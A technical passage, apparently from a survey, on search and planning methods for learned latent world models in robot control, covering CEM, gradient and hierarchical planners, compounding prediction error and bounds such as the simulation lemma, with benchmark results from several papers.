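*Random shooting* is the simplest practical search. The planner draws N action sequences at random, runs a rollout for each and keeps the one with the best score. The method assumes only that good sequences are fairly common. Three of the 27 sequences for the cup reach the goal, so 20 random draws have about a 90% chance of including at least one. If only one sequence in a million worked, the planner would need nearly 700,000 draws for an even chance of finding it.

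A crude search that just keeps the best of its initial samples can still work well if the planner chooses well what to sample. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) compares four planners that use LeWorldModel, each with a budget of 9,000 rollouts. The planners can sample learned skills, a kind of macro-action, instead of basic actions. With skills, the crude search was the best method, or close to it, on three tasks with goals 80 steps away. It succeeded in 77% of trials on Cube, 76% on Reacher and 94% on Two-Room.

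The cross-entropy method (CEM) spreads its samples over several rounds and uses each round to decide where to sample next. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) sets out the version that most latent world models use. In simplified form:

```
mean = 0, spread = 1            (for every number in the plan)
repeat I times:
    draw N action sequences from a bell curve with this mean and spread
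    for each sequence:
        z = latent state of the current observation
        for each of its H actions:
            z = world_model(z, action)
        cost = squared distance between z and the goal's latent state
    elites = the K sequences with the lowest cost
    mean, spread = mean and spread of the elites
return mean
```

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard search settings for Push-T, with 300 sequences per round, 30 rounds, ten elites and six predictions per rollout. A single plan therefore takes 9,000 rollouts and 54,000 predictions, and an agent repeats this computation each time it replans.

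CEM searches near the elites because it assumes that good plans lie close together. But if half of the elites pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their mean may run straight into it. The samples can also settle around a mediocre plan in the early rounds, and once their spread is small, later rounds are unlikely to move away from it.

Jia and colleagues measured how often CEM misses a plan that the world model would score better than any CEM tried. They took 96 Push-T tasks from recordings, so each task had a known solution. With DINO-WM as the world model, CEM solved 62. For each of the 34 failures, they used the model to score the known solution and compared that score with those of all the sequences CEM had tried. In 29 cases the known solution scored best, so the planner would have chosen it if the search had found it.

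Making each round four times larger raised the number of tasks CEM solved from 62 to 70. CEM solved 80, with no extra rollouts, when Jia and colleagues instead replaced 100 of the first 300 samples with actions from demonstrations that had similar starting and end positions. But on Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, CEM failed because the model ranked bad plans too highly, and a four times larger search made no clear difference.

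Giving the planner fewer numbers to choose also makes the search easier. Many world models cover five basic actions with each prediction, and the planner normally chooses all five separately. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) tested choosing one action and repeating it five times. With a sampling planner from Terver and colleagues' work, this raised the number of solved episodes from 35 to 54 out of 96 on a task that requires going through a door in a wall. The planner solved 33 episodes that it had failed before but failed 14 that it had solved, presumably because some plans need finer control.

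### Following the gradient

A world model is a neural network, so a planner can calculate how a small change in each action would change the final cost. It can then adjust all the actions at once:

$$a_{1:H}\leftarrow a_{1:H}-\eta\,\nabla_{a_{1:H}}\big\|\hat z_H(a_{1:H})-z_g\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat z_H$ is the last latent state of the rollout, $z_g$ is the goal's latent state and η sets the size of the adjustment. The planner alternates rollouts and adjustments until the cost stops falling. Thrun, Möller and Linden used this method in 1990. One gradient gives a direction for every number in the plan, while CEM has to estimate a direction from many samples. But the method needs actions that can change gradually, unlike a choice between pushing left and waiting.

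*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) describes three reasons why this often fails on long plans. First, the planner only makes changes that immediately improve the plan, but a plan may have to get worse before it gets better. In Push-T, for example, the pusher may have to go around the block, away from its final position, before it can push from the correct side.

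Second, the gradient for an early action passes back through every later prediction. If each step multiplied the effect of a change by 1.2, 40 steps would multiply it by almost 1,500. If each step multiplied it by 0.8, 40 steps would shrink it to almost nothing. In either case, no single size of adjustment suits all the actions.

The third problem arises when a planner adjusts the predicted states as well as the actions, a common way to avoid long chains. Psenka and colleagues found that a tiny, physically meaningless change to a latent state could make the model predict that the agent would reach the goal in one step without acting.

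Their planner, GRASP, treats every state along the route as a separate guess. At first these states don't have to follow from one another, so the planner can check all the steps in parallel. It minimises the following cost:

$$L=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\|F(\bar s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\big\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\|F(\bar s_t,a_t)-z_g\big\|_2^2$$

F is the world model. The first sum is small if each guessed state matches what the model predicts from the state before it. The second pulls every prediction towards the goal, with a strength set by λ. The bar over $s_t$ means the planner ignores the gradient through that input, which deals with the third problem. GRASP also adds random noise to the guessed states to help them escape dead ends, and every 100 rounds it briefly switches to ordinary gradient descent on a full rollout. Without these switches, its success rate at 40 steps fell from 59%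 to 1.6%.

Psenka and colleagues compared the planners on Push-T with 500 trials per setting. They ran each plan from start to finish without replanning and measured success under the learned world model.

| Horizon | CEM | Gradient descent | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4% | 51.0% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 30.2% | 37.6% | 43.4% |
| 60 | 7.2% | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 70 | 7.8% | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 80 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

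At 40 steps, GRASP's main advantage over CEM is speed. Its median time for a successful plan is 8.5 seconds, compared with 35.3 seconds for CEM. On longer plans GRASP also succeeds more often, but at 80 steps it still fails nine times out of ten.

### Learned guesses about where to search

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which plans without considering every legal move. MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero, but it searches with a learned model instead of the known rules of the game. For every latent state, the model also outputs a policy, which gives a probability to each action, and a value estimate.

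MuZero builds its tree of possible futures one state at a time:

1. The search starts at the current state and moves down the tree, choosing one action at each state, until it reaches an action it hasn't tried there before.
2. The world model predicts the reward and the next latent state for that action, and the search adds the new state to the tree.
3. The model estimates the new state's policy and value.
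4. The search uses the value to update the averages for all the actions on the path that led there.
5. After a fixed number of repeats, the agent chooses among the actions at the top of the tree, favouring those that the search tried most often.

In step 1, the search takes the action with the highest total of two terms. In simplified form, the total is:

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

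Q is the average value the search has found after action a, P is the probability the policy gives that action, N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s,a) counts how often the search took the action there, and c sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose the policy gives 70% to a right push, 25% to waiting and 5% to a left push, and the search has tried them 12, 3 and 1 times. With c = 1, the second term is about 0.22 for the right push, 0.25 for waiting and 0.10 for the left push. The search will try waiting next unless another action's average value is high enough to make up the difference. An action with a low probability therefore gets few visits, but the search may still try it.

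MuZero used 800 such repeats per move in board games and only 50 in Atari games. So few are enough because the policy narrows the tree and the value estimate replaces everything below the last state. In the tree from Kearns and colleagues' proof, a perfect value estimate would lead straight to the reward. But if the policy gives the winning move a tiny probability, the search may never try it, and if the value estimate is wrong, the search may abandon a good branch. To improve both, training pushes the policy towards the actions that the search selected most often and the value estimate towards the results that followed. This training requires rewards, and the basic method also requires a short list of possible actions, which a robot arm doesn't have.

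Planners for robot arms can instead start from a learned guess. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) describes LEAP, which works with an unmodified LeWorldModel. A small network trained on demonstrations proposes a whole action sequence, and LEAP refines it by following gradients through the world model. On three of the four test tasks, LEAP also refines variations of the proposal, for a total of 32 candidates on Push-T and four on each of the other two. Across all four simulated tasks, with 100 trials each, LEAP raised the average success rate from 77.5% with CEM to 94.8% and added only 0.08 seconds of planning time per trial.

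This gain can't be attributed to better search alone, because LEAP also receives a numerical description of the goal, while CEM receives only an image. The second part of LEAP's objective decodes the predicted latent state into quantities such as positions and compares them with those of the goal.

*Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps CEM but sets its first mean to a predicted action sequence instead of zeros. An inverse dynamics network predicts an action that leads from the current latent state towards the goal, and the world model predicts the resulting state. These two steps repeat until the plan is complete. The sequence doesn't have to be accurate, because later rounds of CEM can correct it. Together with changes to the training of the world model, this method averaged 96% on four tasks with goals 25 steps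 away, compared with 85.8% for LeWorldModel.

### Planning at two time scales

A good starting point doesn't shorten the plan. *Hierarchical* planners divide long tasks into parts, as people usually do. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) presents HWM, which adds a second, slower world model and a second search to an existing planner.

Its main test is picking up an object with a real robot arm and placing it elsewhere, given only a photograph of the final scene. Assran and colleagues had already done this task with V-JEPA 2-AC, but they also supplied photographs of the intermediate stages. Without those, the planner takes shortcuts such as moving the empty gripper towards the destination. This makes the scene look more like the final photograph, whereas fetching the object first may make it look less like it.

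HWM uses V-JEPA 2-AC as its low-level model, which predicts the result of one basic action. The high-level model predicts the result of a macro-action, which can cover several seconds. It trains on robot video clips up to four seconds long, each with three frames as waypoints: the first, the last and a random one in between. An action encoder network compresses all the basic actions between two waypoints into a macro-action of four numbers. The high-level model learns to predict the latent state at the next waypoint from the macro-action and what came before. The encoder and the high-level model train together, so the four numbers come to represent whatever helps with that prediction.

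Planning then consists of two nested searches:

1. The planner encodes the current image and the goal photograph as latent states.
2. A CEM search looks for the two macro-actions whose predicted end state is closest to the goal.
3. The state predicted after the first macro-action becomes the subgoal.
4. A second CEM search looks for the two basic actions whose predicted result is closest to the subgoal.
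5. The robot carries out the first basic action, and both searches start again.

Step 4 works because both models use the same latent space, so the low-level planner can aim for a state that the high-level model predicted. No one has to define the subgoals by hand or train a policy to reach them.

The two searches also need fewer predictions than one long search. On the real robot, the original planner samples 2,400 sequences of six actions in each of 15 rounds, which takes 216,000 predictions. HWM's high-level search takes 3,000 × 15 × 2 = 90,000 predictions and its low-level search takes 800 × 5 × 2 = 8,000, for a total of 98,000.

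A macro-action has no physical meaning, so its numbers have no obvious size limit. HWM stores the last 4,096 macro-actions from training and cuts off any sampled number that falls outside the middle 96% of the stored values. This keeps the search close to the macro-actions the high-level model learned from.

### What the hierarchy achieved

The researchers compared HWM with V-JEPA 2-AC alone and with three robot policies. None of these systems was trained in the test setting. The two policies whose names begin with π take instructions in words, and the other systems use the goal photograph.

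| Method | Goal given as | Pick and place a cup | Pick and place a box | Open or close a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HWM | Image | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC alone | Image | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Octo | Image | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| π0-FAST-DROID | Words | 52% | 18% | – |
| π0.5-DROID | Words | 68% | 36% | – |

The gap between 0% and 70% is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison with the π policies is less certain. Each pick-and-place figure comes from five trials on each of ten arrangements, and repeats of the same arrangement mostly ended the same way. The result is therefore closer to a test on ten tasks than on 50, so the difference between 70% and 68% is not meaningful. A photograph also specifies the final position more exactly than a sentence does. Still, HWM performed about as well as these policies after training on about 77 times less data, which is impressive.

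A further experiment tested whether V-JEPA 2-AC had failed because of its predictions or its search. The researchers gave it a photograph of the gripper grasping the object as a subgoal before the final goal. Its success rate rose from 0% to 80% for both objects. HWM also reached 80% with the same photographs. Evidently, the low-level model could predict well enough and had lacked only a sensible intermediate target. Octo reached only 20% and 10% with this help, so a good subgoal isn't enough for every system.

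On Push-T, the benefit grew with the distance to the goal. Here the researchers added the hierarchy to DINO-WM:

| Steps between start and goal | DINO-WM | DINO-WM with hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 89% |
| 50 | 55% | 78% |
| 75 | 17% | 61% |

Size doesn't explain the gain, even though the extra model makes the whole system larger. A single-level model with 98 million weights reached 15% success at 75 steps, while the hierarchy reached 61% with 94 million. In a third system, tested in simulated mazes with layouts it hadn't encountered in training, the hierarchy also raised success on the longest routes from 44% to 83%.

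*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* also reports that HWM needs up to three times less planning compute. For Push-T, this figure comes from comparing the time per plan on 50-step tasks, across many search settings for both planners. It doesn't apply to the 61% result. With the settings listed for 75 steps, a single-level plan takes 300,000 predictions and a hierarchical one takes 240,000, half of them from a model three times the size.

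Compressing each macro-action into a short code, so that the high-level planner didn't have to choose every basic action within it, raised success on the longest maze routes from 37% to 83%. On the robot, macro-actions of four numbers worked best. With too few numbers, a macro-action couldn't describe a useful plan, and with too many, the search produced subgoals that were harder for the low-level planner to reach.

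Most of HWM's remaining failures on the robot were near misses or errors in judging depth. The paper suggests that the high-level subgoals lose some of the detail needed for precise movements. The low-level search sends back no feedback to correct this, so the high-level planner doesn't detect an unreachable subgoal until the robot has moved.

### A separate latent space for each level

Sharing one latent space makes it easy to pass down subgoals, but the high-level planner then has to match details that may not matter. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own latent space. The lowest level is LeWorldModel, and each higher level takes its input from the level below and predicts twice as far ahead at each step.

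Zhang and colleagues' clearest result comes from Visual AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must walk to a goal in a maze. The robot's legs move quickly and are hard to predict several seconds ahead, while its location changes slowly. Training therefore favours leaving the legs out of the higher levels. They confirmed this by training small networks to predict both location and leg pose from the latent states. Location remained easy to recover at every level, but leg pose became harder at higher levels. This suits the task, because a planner that compares leg poses may rate a state near the goal as badly as one far away.

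The planner uses gradient descent at every level, starting at the top. The top level plans towards the goal, and its first predicted state becomes the subgoal for the level below. The lowest level outputs the basic actions. LeWorldModel alone succeeded in 18% of trials. Two levels raised this to 39% and three levels to 73%, with less computation than the single level used. A fourth level lowered it to 63%.

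Zhang and colleagues then separated the effect of the new latent spaces from the effect of the subgoals. First, they let the lowest level plan the whole route, but measured its distance to the goal in a higher level's latent space. In the three-level model, this succeeded at most 22% of the time, compared with 73% for full hierarchical planning. When they kept the subgoals but made all three levels share one latent space, as in HWM, the success rate was a little over half that of H-JEPA. The two changes seem to work best together, at least in this maze. In a simpler maze with four rooms, H-JEPA and the shared-space version performed about equally well.

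Adding levels also requires longer recordings. On Push-T, two levels matched or beat LeWorldModel, but three did badly. Zhang and colleagues think this is because many Push-T recordings are too short to provide examples for the third level, which left the model with only 58% of the usual training data. On Droid's recordings of real robots, a second level brought the planned paths closer to those of the human operators. No robot carried out these plans, so H-JEPA has not yet been shown to work on a physical machine.

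Each level adds its own search, and some newer methods replace searches with learned guesses. H-JEPA's planner typically improves its candidates over 30 to 90 rounds at each level. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) replaces these rounds with a network that proposes several candidates in a single pass, and the planner picks the best one.

*FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) removes the high-level search. It trains a network on demonstrations of a task to predict which latent state should come next. The demonstrations can be videos without recorded actions. When the agent performs the task, the network predicts a subgoal, and CEM uses an ordinary world model to find actions that reach it. If several subgoals are plausible, the planner runs CEM for each and picks the one it can get closest to. The planner doesn't need a goal image, which is useful because there is often no picture of the result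 before the task is done.

Masip and colleagues tested FF-JEPA in simulation on block pushing, tabletop tasks with a robot arm, and a four-legged robot navigating a building. On long tasks, it did better than planners that search towards a goal image, including hierarchical ones. It performed about as well as a policy trained on the same demonstrations with the actions included. It is less flexible than HWM, which can pursue any goal that someone can photograph. FF-JEPA needs demonstrations of each task, and Masip and colleagues didn't test it on instructions missing from its training.

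## Why do predictions get worse as plans get longer?

A mistake in the first step of a rollout affects every later step, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) attributes compounding error to the combination of an imperfect model and, from the second step on, slightly wrong inputs. Such an input may even be a state that can't occur in the real environment, in which case nothing in training prepared the model for it.

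### How errors build up

Let e be the largest error the model adds in a single step, and let L be the largest factor by which one step in the real environment can multiply the distance between two states. If the predicted state is a distance $E_k$ from the real one after k steps, the next step can stretch that distance to $L E_k$, and the model can add another e:

$$E_{k+1}\le e+L\,E_k,\qquad E_0=0$$

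Over H steps this gives $e+eL+eL^2+\dots+eL^{H-1}$, which adds up to:

$$E_H\le e\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

If L is exactly 1, the sum is simply eH. With e = 0.01, the largest possible errors are:

| Horizon | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1,378 |

An error in the cup's predicted position can stay the same size, shrink or grow, depending on where the cup is. In the middle of the table, a push moves the cup one place wherever it is, so the error stays the same size (L = 1). Errors shrink at the wall. If the model puts the cup at 1 when it is at 0, a left push moves the predicted cup to 0 while the wall keeps the real cup there. Errors grow at the open edge. If the model puts the cup at 4 when it has fallen, every left push moves only the predicted cup, and the gap widens from one place to two, then three.

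Improving the model helps much less when L is above 1. With L = 1, halving e doubles the number of steps before the error reaches a given size. With L = 1.1, halving e adds only about seven steps, because 1.1 to the seventh power is close to 2. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) argues that values above 1 are normal for chaotic systems and for robots that touch and move objects.

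The formula gives an upper bound, and real errors may partly cancel out. They also can't grow forever. Li and colleagues measured the squared error of MoSim, a one-step model with built-in physics, on a simulated walking humanoid. It rose from 0.7 after one step to 9.3 after 16, but then only to 17.5 after 100 and 20.4 after 200. Presumably a prediction unrelated to the real state can't get much worse. But the formula can also underestimate the error, because it holds only if the one-step error stays below e at every state the rollout visits, including states unlike any in the training data.

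### From wrong states to wrong scores

A planner can tolerate a wrong state if the score still comes out right. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns, co-author of the sparse sampling algorithm, helped to prove in 2002, limits how wrong a predicted total reward can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version for a fixed horizon:

$$|V-\hat V|\le \varepsilon_R H+\varepsilon_T\,\frac{H(H-1)}{4}$$

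$V$ is the total reward a policy earns in the real environment over $H$ steps, and $\hat V$ is the total it earns in the model. A fixed action sequence counts as a policy here. The reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in predicting it.

The other term, $\varepsilon_T$, measures errors in predicting the next state. It is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted probabilities of each possible next state. If a push slips 10% of the time but the model never predicts a slip, the differences are 0.1 for a slip and 0.1 for a normal push, so $\varepsilon_T$ is 0.2. Half of this, 10%, is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong states.

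An error in a predicted reward affects only the step where it occurs, but an error in a predicted state can affect every later reward. A state error in the first step can affect H − 1 rewards, one in the second step H − 2, and so on. These numbers add up to H(H−1)/2, which is why the second term grows with the square of the horizon.

Lobel and Parr showed that this overcounts on long plans. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the lemma keeps adding another 1% even after there is nothing left to misplace. They instead tracked how much probability the real and predicted outcomes still share. At least 99% of the shared part survives each step, so after t steps at least $0.99^t$ remains. Their bound is:

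$$|V-\hat V|\le H-(1-\varepsilon_R)\,\frac{2}{\varepsilon_T}\Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon_T}{2}\big)^H\Big)$$

With perfect reward predictions and 1% of the probability misplaced per step, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Horizon | Highest possible reward | Original lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 50 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| 200 | 200 | 199 | 113 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,248 | 401 |

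At 500 steps, the original lemma allows an error more than twice the highest possible total reward, so it isn't a useful limit. The new bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because some models reach it exactly. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for every step that begins with the cup on the table. The cup never falls, but the model gives it a 1% chance of falling at each step. Over 50 steps, the robot gets 50 and the model predicts 39.5, a gap of 10.5, which is the most the new bound allows.

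### Is the horizon to blame, or the loss?

*A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) concludes from the simulation lemma that error grows with the square of the horizon, and describes this as a major problem for learned models. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) replies that the same lemma shows only linear growth.

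Part of this disagreement depends on whether error is measured in absolute terms or as a share of the highest possible reward, which also grows with the horizon. In the table above, the original bound is 4.5% of that reward at ten steps and 24.5% at 50, so the relative error grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, while the absolute error grows quadratically.

Jiang argues that linear growth in error is about the best possible. Error grows at least this fast in almost every method that learns from single steps, and popular methods that learn values without a world model often do worse when they have to find a good policy. Theory therefore gives no reason to expect long horizons to hurt world models more than other methods, though world models have that reputation in practice.

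Jiang's proposed explanation is that developers train on the wrong one-step error. The lemma's error term compares probabilities, but many models output a single next state and are trained to minimize its squared distance from the real one. Suppose the cup really moves to 3 and the model predicts 3.01. The squared error is only 0.0001, but the model has put all its probability on a state that didn't occur, so $\varepsilon_T$ takes its highest possible value, 2, and the lemma guarantees nothing. The same happens with the blurred cup from the discussion of pixel losses, which has a low squared error but is an image no camera would record. Jiang cites a 2017 finding by Erik Talvitie that models of raw pixels easily produce such impossible images, and that this often leads to errors that compound badly.

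A small distance is good enough if nearby states have similar values:

$$|V(s)-V(s')|\le K\,\|s-s'\|$$

Here V(s) is the total reward a policy earns from state s inside the model, and K limits how fast V can change with s. In the middle of the table, a cup at 3.01 is worth about as much as a cup at 3, but at the edge, a tiny difference in position can change the score from 0 to −10. Because this condition concerns values inside the learned model, developers can check it and perhaps train for it, which they can't do with the real environment.

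This does not remove the exponential growth, however. If the dynamics multiply small differences at every step, two nearby states will soon earn different rewards, and K becomes very large for long horizons. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that, for a fixed action sequence, applies only if L times the discount factor is below 1. With L = 1.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the product is 1.089, so the bound gives no guarantee.

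Even where such bounds apply, they are poor estimates of the real error. Timor and colleagues tested their bound on 525 simulated combinations of an environment, a policy and an imperfect model. It held every time, but at the median it was about 65 times the real error. Scaling it down would make it invalid, because in a few cases the real error came within 0.1% of the bound.

Losses based on rewards can favour a wrong model when chance is involved, as Jiang shows with a small example. Training in the style of MuZero runs the model forward under recorded actions and checks only whether it predicts the right rewards. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a left or a right push earns a point, and a robot sees the coin before it pushes. A correct model simulates its own toss, which matches the recorded toss only half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5. A wrong model in which either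 push always earns half a point has an average squared error of 0.25. But the wrong model predicts that a robot that watches the coin will earn half a point, when the robot can earn the whole point every time.

### Why search makes matters worse

So far, the action sequence has been fixed in advance. But a planner chooses the sequence by its predicted score, which favours sequences that the model scores too highly.

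Suppose only one candidate is safe. It leaves the cup at position 1, for a score of −3, and the model predicts this correctly. All the other candidates knock the cup off the table, for a score of −10. The model predicts 99% of these falls. For the other 1%, it predicts that the cup will stop at the goal, for a score of 0. One such mistake is enough to make the planner choose a candidate that knocks the cup off the table, because 0 is higher than −3.

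If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 10% with ten unsafe candidates, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300, the number CEM samples per round on Push-T. A more thorough search makes the robot more likely to drop the cup, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed. Most tasks have more good candidates, which weakens the effect. But CEM draws its next samples around the best-scoring ones, so an overrated sequence leads to more samples like it.

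Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, looked for such mistakes directly. They took a recorded action and treated the state it had led to as the goal. Then they used the model's gradient to find a nearby action whose predicted result was closer to that goal than the recorded action's. They ran both actions in the simulator from the same starting state. The recorded action reaches the goal by definition, so a perfect model could not rank any other action above it. In all four environments, they found actions that the model ranked higher but that ended farther from the goal.

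They then added a term to the training loss that penalises the model when these nearby actions come out better, on average, than the recorded ones. LeWorldModel improved on all six tests, by 0.2 to 6 percentage points. The largest gain, from 82% to 95.8%, came from a related model called SMWM on a stricter version of Two-Room, which is useful because random actions already solve 30% of the ordinary Two-Room trials. Each figure comes from a single trained copy of the model, so the smaller gains may reflect variation between training runs.

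### Accurate predictions and bad plans

Developers can't reliably find the best model for planning by picking the one with the lowest one-step prediction error. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reports a case in which this method works badly. Singh independently reproduced LeWorldModel on Two-Room, using about $24 of rented computing time for training, and compared three *checkpoints*, or saved copies of a trained model.

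Maes and colleagues released one of the three checkpoints, and Singh trained the other two. Singh's first checkpoint had a mistake in its training data. The model received only one of the five basic actions that each prediction covers, so it lacked the information to predict most of the movement. Singh then found four conventions in the released code that the configuration files didn't mention, and fixed the mistake in the second checkpoint, which follows all four.

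The original paper and its code also specify different test settings. The code puts the goal 25 steps ahead and gives the agent 50 steps to reach it, while the paper's appendix puts the goal 100 steps ahead and allows 150 steps. The released checkpoint succeeded in 84% of trials with the code's settings and 14% with the appendix's, so only the code's settings are consistent with the published success rate of about 87%.

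Singh tested the distant goals with both step budgets. The one-step error below is the model's error divided by the error from predicting that nothing moves, so a value of 1 would mean the model does no better than that prediction. Each success rate comes from 50 trials.

| Checkpoint | One-step error | Goal 25 steps ahead, 50 allowed | Goal 100 ahead, 50 allowed | Goal 100 ahead, 150 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
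| Singh's earlier one | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected one | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Better predictions went with better planning for nearby goals, but for distant goals the checkpoint with by far the worst predictions was by far the best planner. A developer choosing by one-step error would have picked the corrected checkpoint and reached 20% or 26% of the distant goals instead of 54% or 80%. Singh calls this picking the worst of the three. The released checkpoint did slightly worse than the corrected one, but with 50 trials that difference could easily be chance.

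The two accurate checkpoints failed by going too far. Given 50 steps, they finished an average of 117 and 123 units from the goal, in an arena about 192 units wide. The inaccurate checkpoint finished 41 units away, and taking random actions left the agent 111 units away. More time improved the inaccurate checkpoint's result by 26 points, but the others' by only two and six. Singh suggests that a more accurate model may steer the search towards extreme actions, but did not test this.

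The result doesn't show that inaccuracy helps, because the inaccurate checkpoint also used one past frame while the other two used three, and this difference might explain the whole effect. Singh also trained each version only once, and another of Singh's tests gives good reason to distrust findings from so few checkpoints. In that test, the earlier checkpoint's success rate was 39 percentage points higher for goals in the agent's own room than for equally distant goals behind the wall. The difference was far too large to be due to chance, and Singh had fixed the analysis in advance, but it disappeared on the corrected checkpoint.

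Each plan covered only 25 basic actions, in five predictions, so errors were not compounding over 100 predictions. The plan also usually ended well short of a goal 100 steps away. The planner scores each plan by the distance between its last latent state and the goal's latent state, which may be a poor guide when the goal is still far off, even if every prediction is correct.

### Shorter rollouts, replanning and ensembles

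The simplest remedy is to stop the rollout early. MBPO, a 2019 method that trains a policy partly on a model's predictions, used rollouts of fewer than about ten steps, which Luo and colleagues attribute to compounding error. In the earlier example with L = 1.1, the error is at most 0.16 after ten steps and at most 11.6 after 50. But a short rollout leaves out later effects unless a value estimate, which has errors of its own, accounts for them.

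An agent that replans often can still plan far ahead, but it starts each new plan from what it currently observes. *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a modified LeWorldModel. On Push-T, the agent reached the goal in 38% of trials when it carried out a 50-action plan without new observations, and in 56% when it replanned after every five actions. On Two-Room, the success rate was 55% either way. The figures come from two separate experiments, so something besides replanning may have differed.

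Replanning doesn't correct the model, as the wet table example showed, and this may be why replanning didn't improve results on Two-Room. It also takes more computation, in this case ten searches instead of one.

Another remedy addresses the overrated plans themselves. An *ensemble* is a set of models trained separately on the same task. Where the models disagree, at least some of them must be wrong, so the planner can subtract a penalty for disagreement:

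$$S_{\text{cautious}}=\text{mean}(S_1,\dots,S_n)-\kappa\,\text{sd}(S_1,\dots,S_n)$$

$S_1$ to $S_n$ are the scores that the models give a candidate sequence, sd is their standard deviation, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose four of five models fail to predict a fall and give a score of 0, while the fifth correctly gives −10. The mean is −2, which is still higher than the safe plan's −3. The standard deviation is 4, so with κ = 1 the cautious score is −6, and the planner picks the safe plan.

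The penalty does nothing if all five models make the same mistake. This is a real danger because the models usually learn from the same recordings and share any gaps in them. A strong penalty can also rule out good plans merely because they are unfamiliar. MBPO used an ensemble, but the 2026 papers on multi-step prediction discussed below don't compare their models with one, so it is unclear how much a penalty would help LeWorldModel and related models.

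### Predicting many steps at once

A model can avoid feeding its own predictions back in by directly predicting the state after several actions. Hierarchical planners do something similar when they predict the result of a whole macro-action. In 2019, Asadi and colleagues built an early multi-step model with a separate function for each number of steps, all starting from the real first state. On three simple control tasks, with up to eight steps of look-ahead, policies trained with this model performed at least as well as those trained with a one-step model. Training its H functions took H times as much computation as training a one-step model.

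According to Li and colleagues, direct prediction shifts the difficulty of a long horizon from running the model to training it, because the combined effect of 100 actions is much harder to learn than the effect of one. Direct prediction is better only if its error stays below the total error a one-step model would accumulate.

Their own model, DPWM, compresses an action sequence of any length into a single vector and predicts the final state in one pass. On the humanoid, its squared error after 200 steps was 7.8, compared with MoSim's 20.4. They also ran a useful check on where the gain comes from. ADM, an existing model, processes the actions one after another and normally trains on at most three steps. Li and colleagues retrained it on sequences of up to 100 steps and compared the errors, this time on a normalised scale:

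| Steps ahead | DPWM, trained on up to 100 steps | ADM, trained on up to 100 | ADM, trained on up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.89 |

Most of the improvement came from training on long sequences rather than from predicting in one pass, but the retrained ADM's error one step ahead was more than twice as large. Terver and colleagues had seen a milder form of this trade-off when they lengthened the rollouts used in training.

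Li and colleagues tested DPWM's predictions but did not use it for planning. A planner may also need to know what happens along the way, for example whether the cup passes over the edge. DPWM can predict each intermediate state separately from a shorter action sequence, but nothing ensures that these predictions are consistent with one another.

Feng and colleagues' PPWM predicts ten latent states, covering 50 basic actions on Push-T, in a single pass. Information flows from earlier states to later ones inside the network, but the network doesn't take its finished predictions back as inputs. They compared PPWM with LeWorldModel and with Gao and Xu's variant, Fast LeWorldModel, which also predicts several steps at once but without passing information between them. All three used the same encoder. CEM planned 50 actions, which the agent carried out without replanning. The errors below are averages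 over the ten predictions.

| Task | Error: LeWorldModel | Error: Fast version | Error: PPWM | Success: LeWorldModel | Success: Fast version | Success: PPWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0.034 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 35% | 38% | 46% |
| Push-T | 0.097 | 0.053 | 0.049 | 35% | 35% | 38% |
| Two-Room | 0.187 | 0.111 | 0.078 | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| Reacher | 0.020 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 77% | 51% | 97% |

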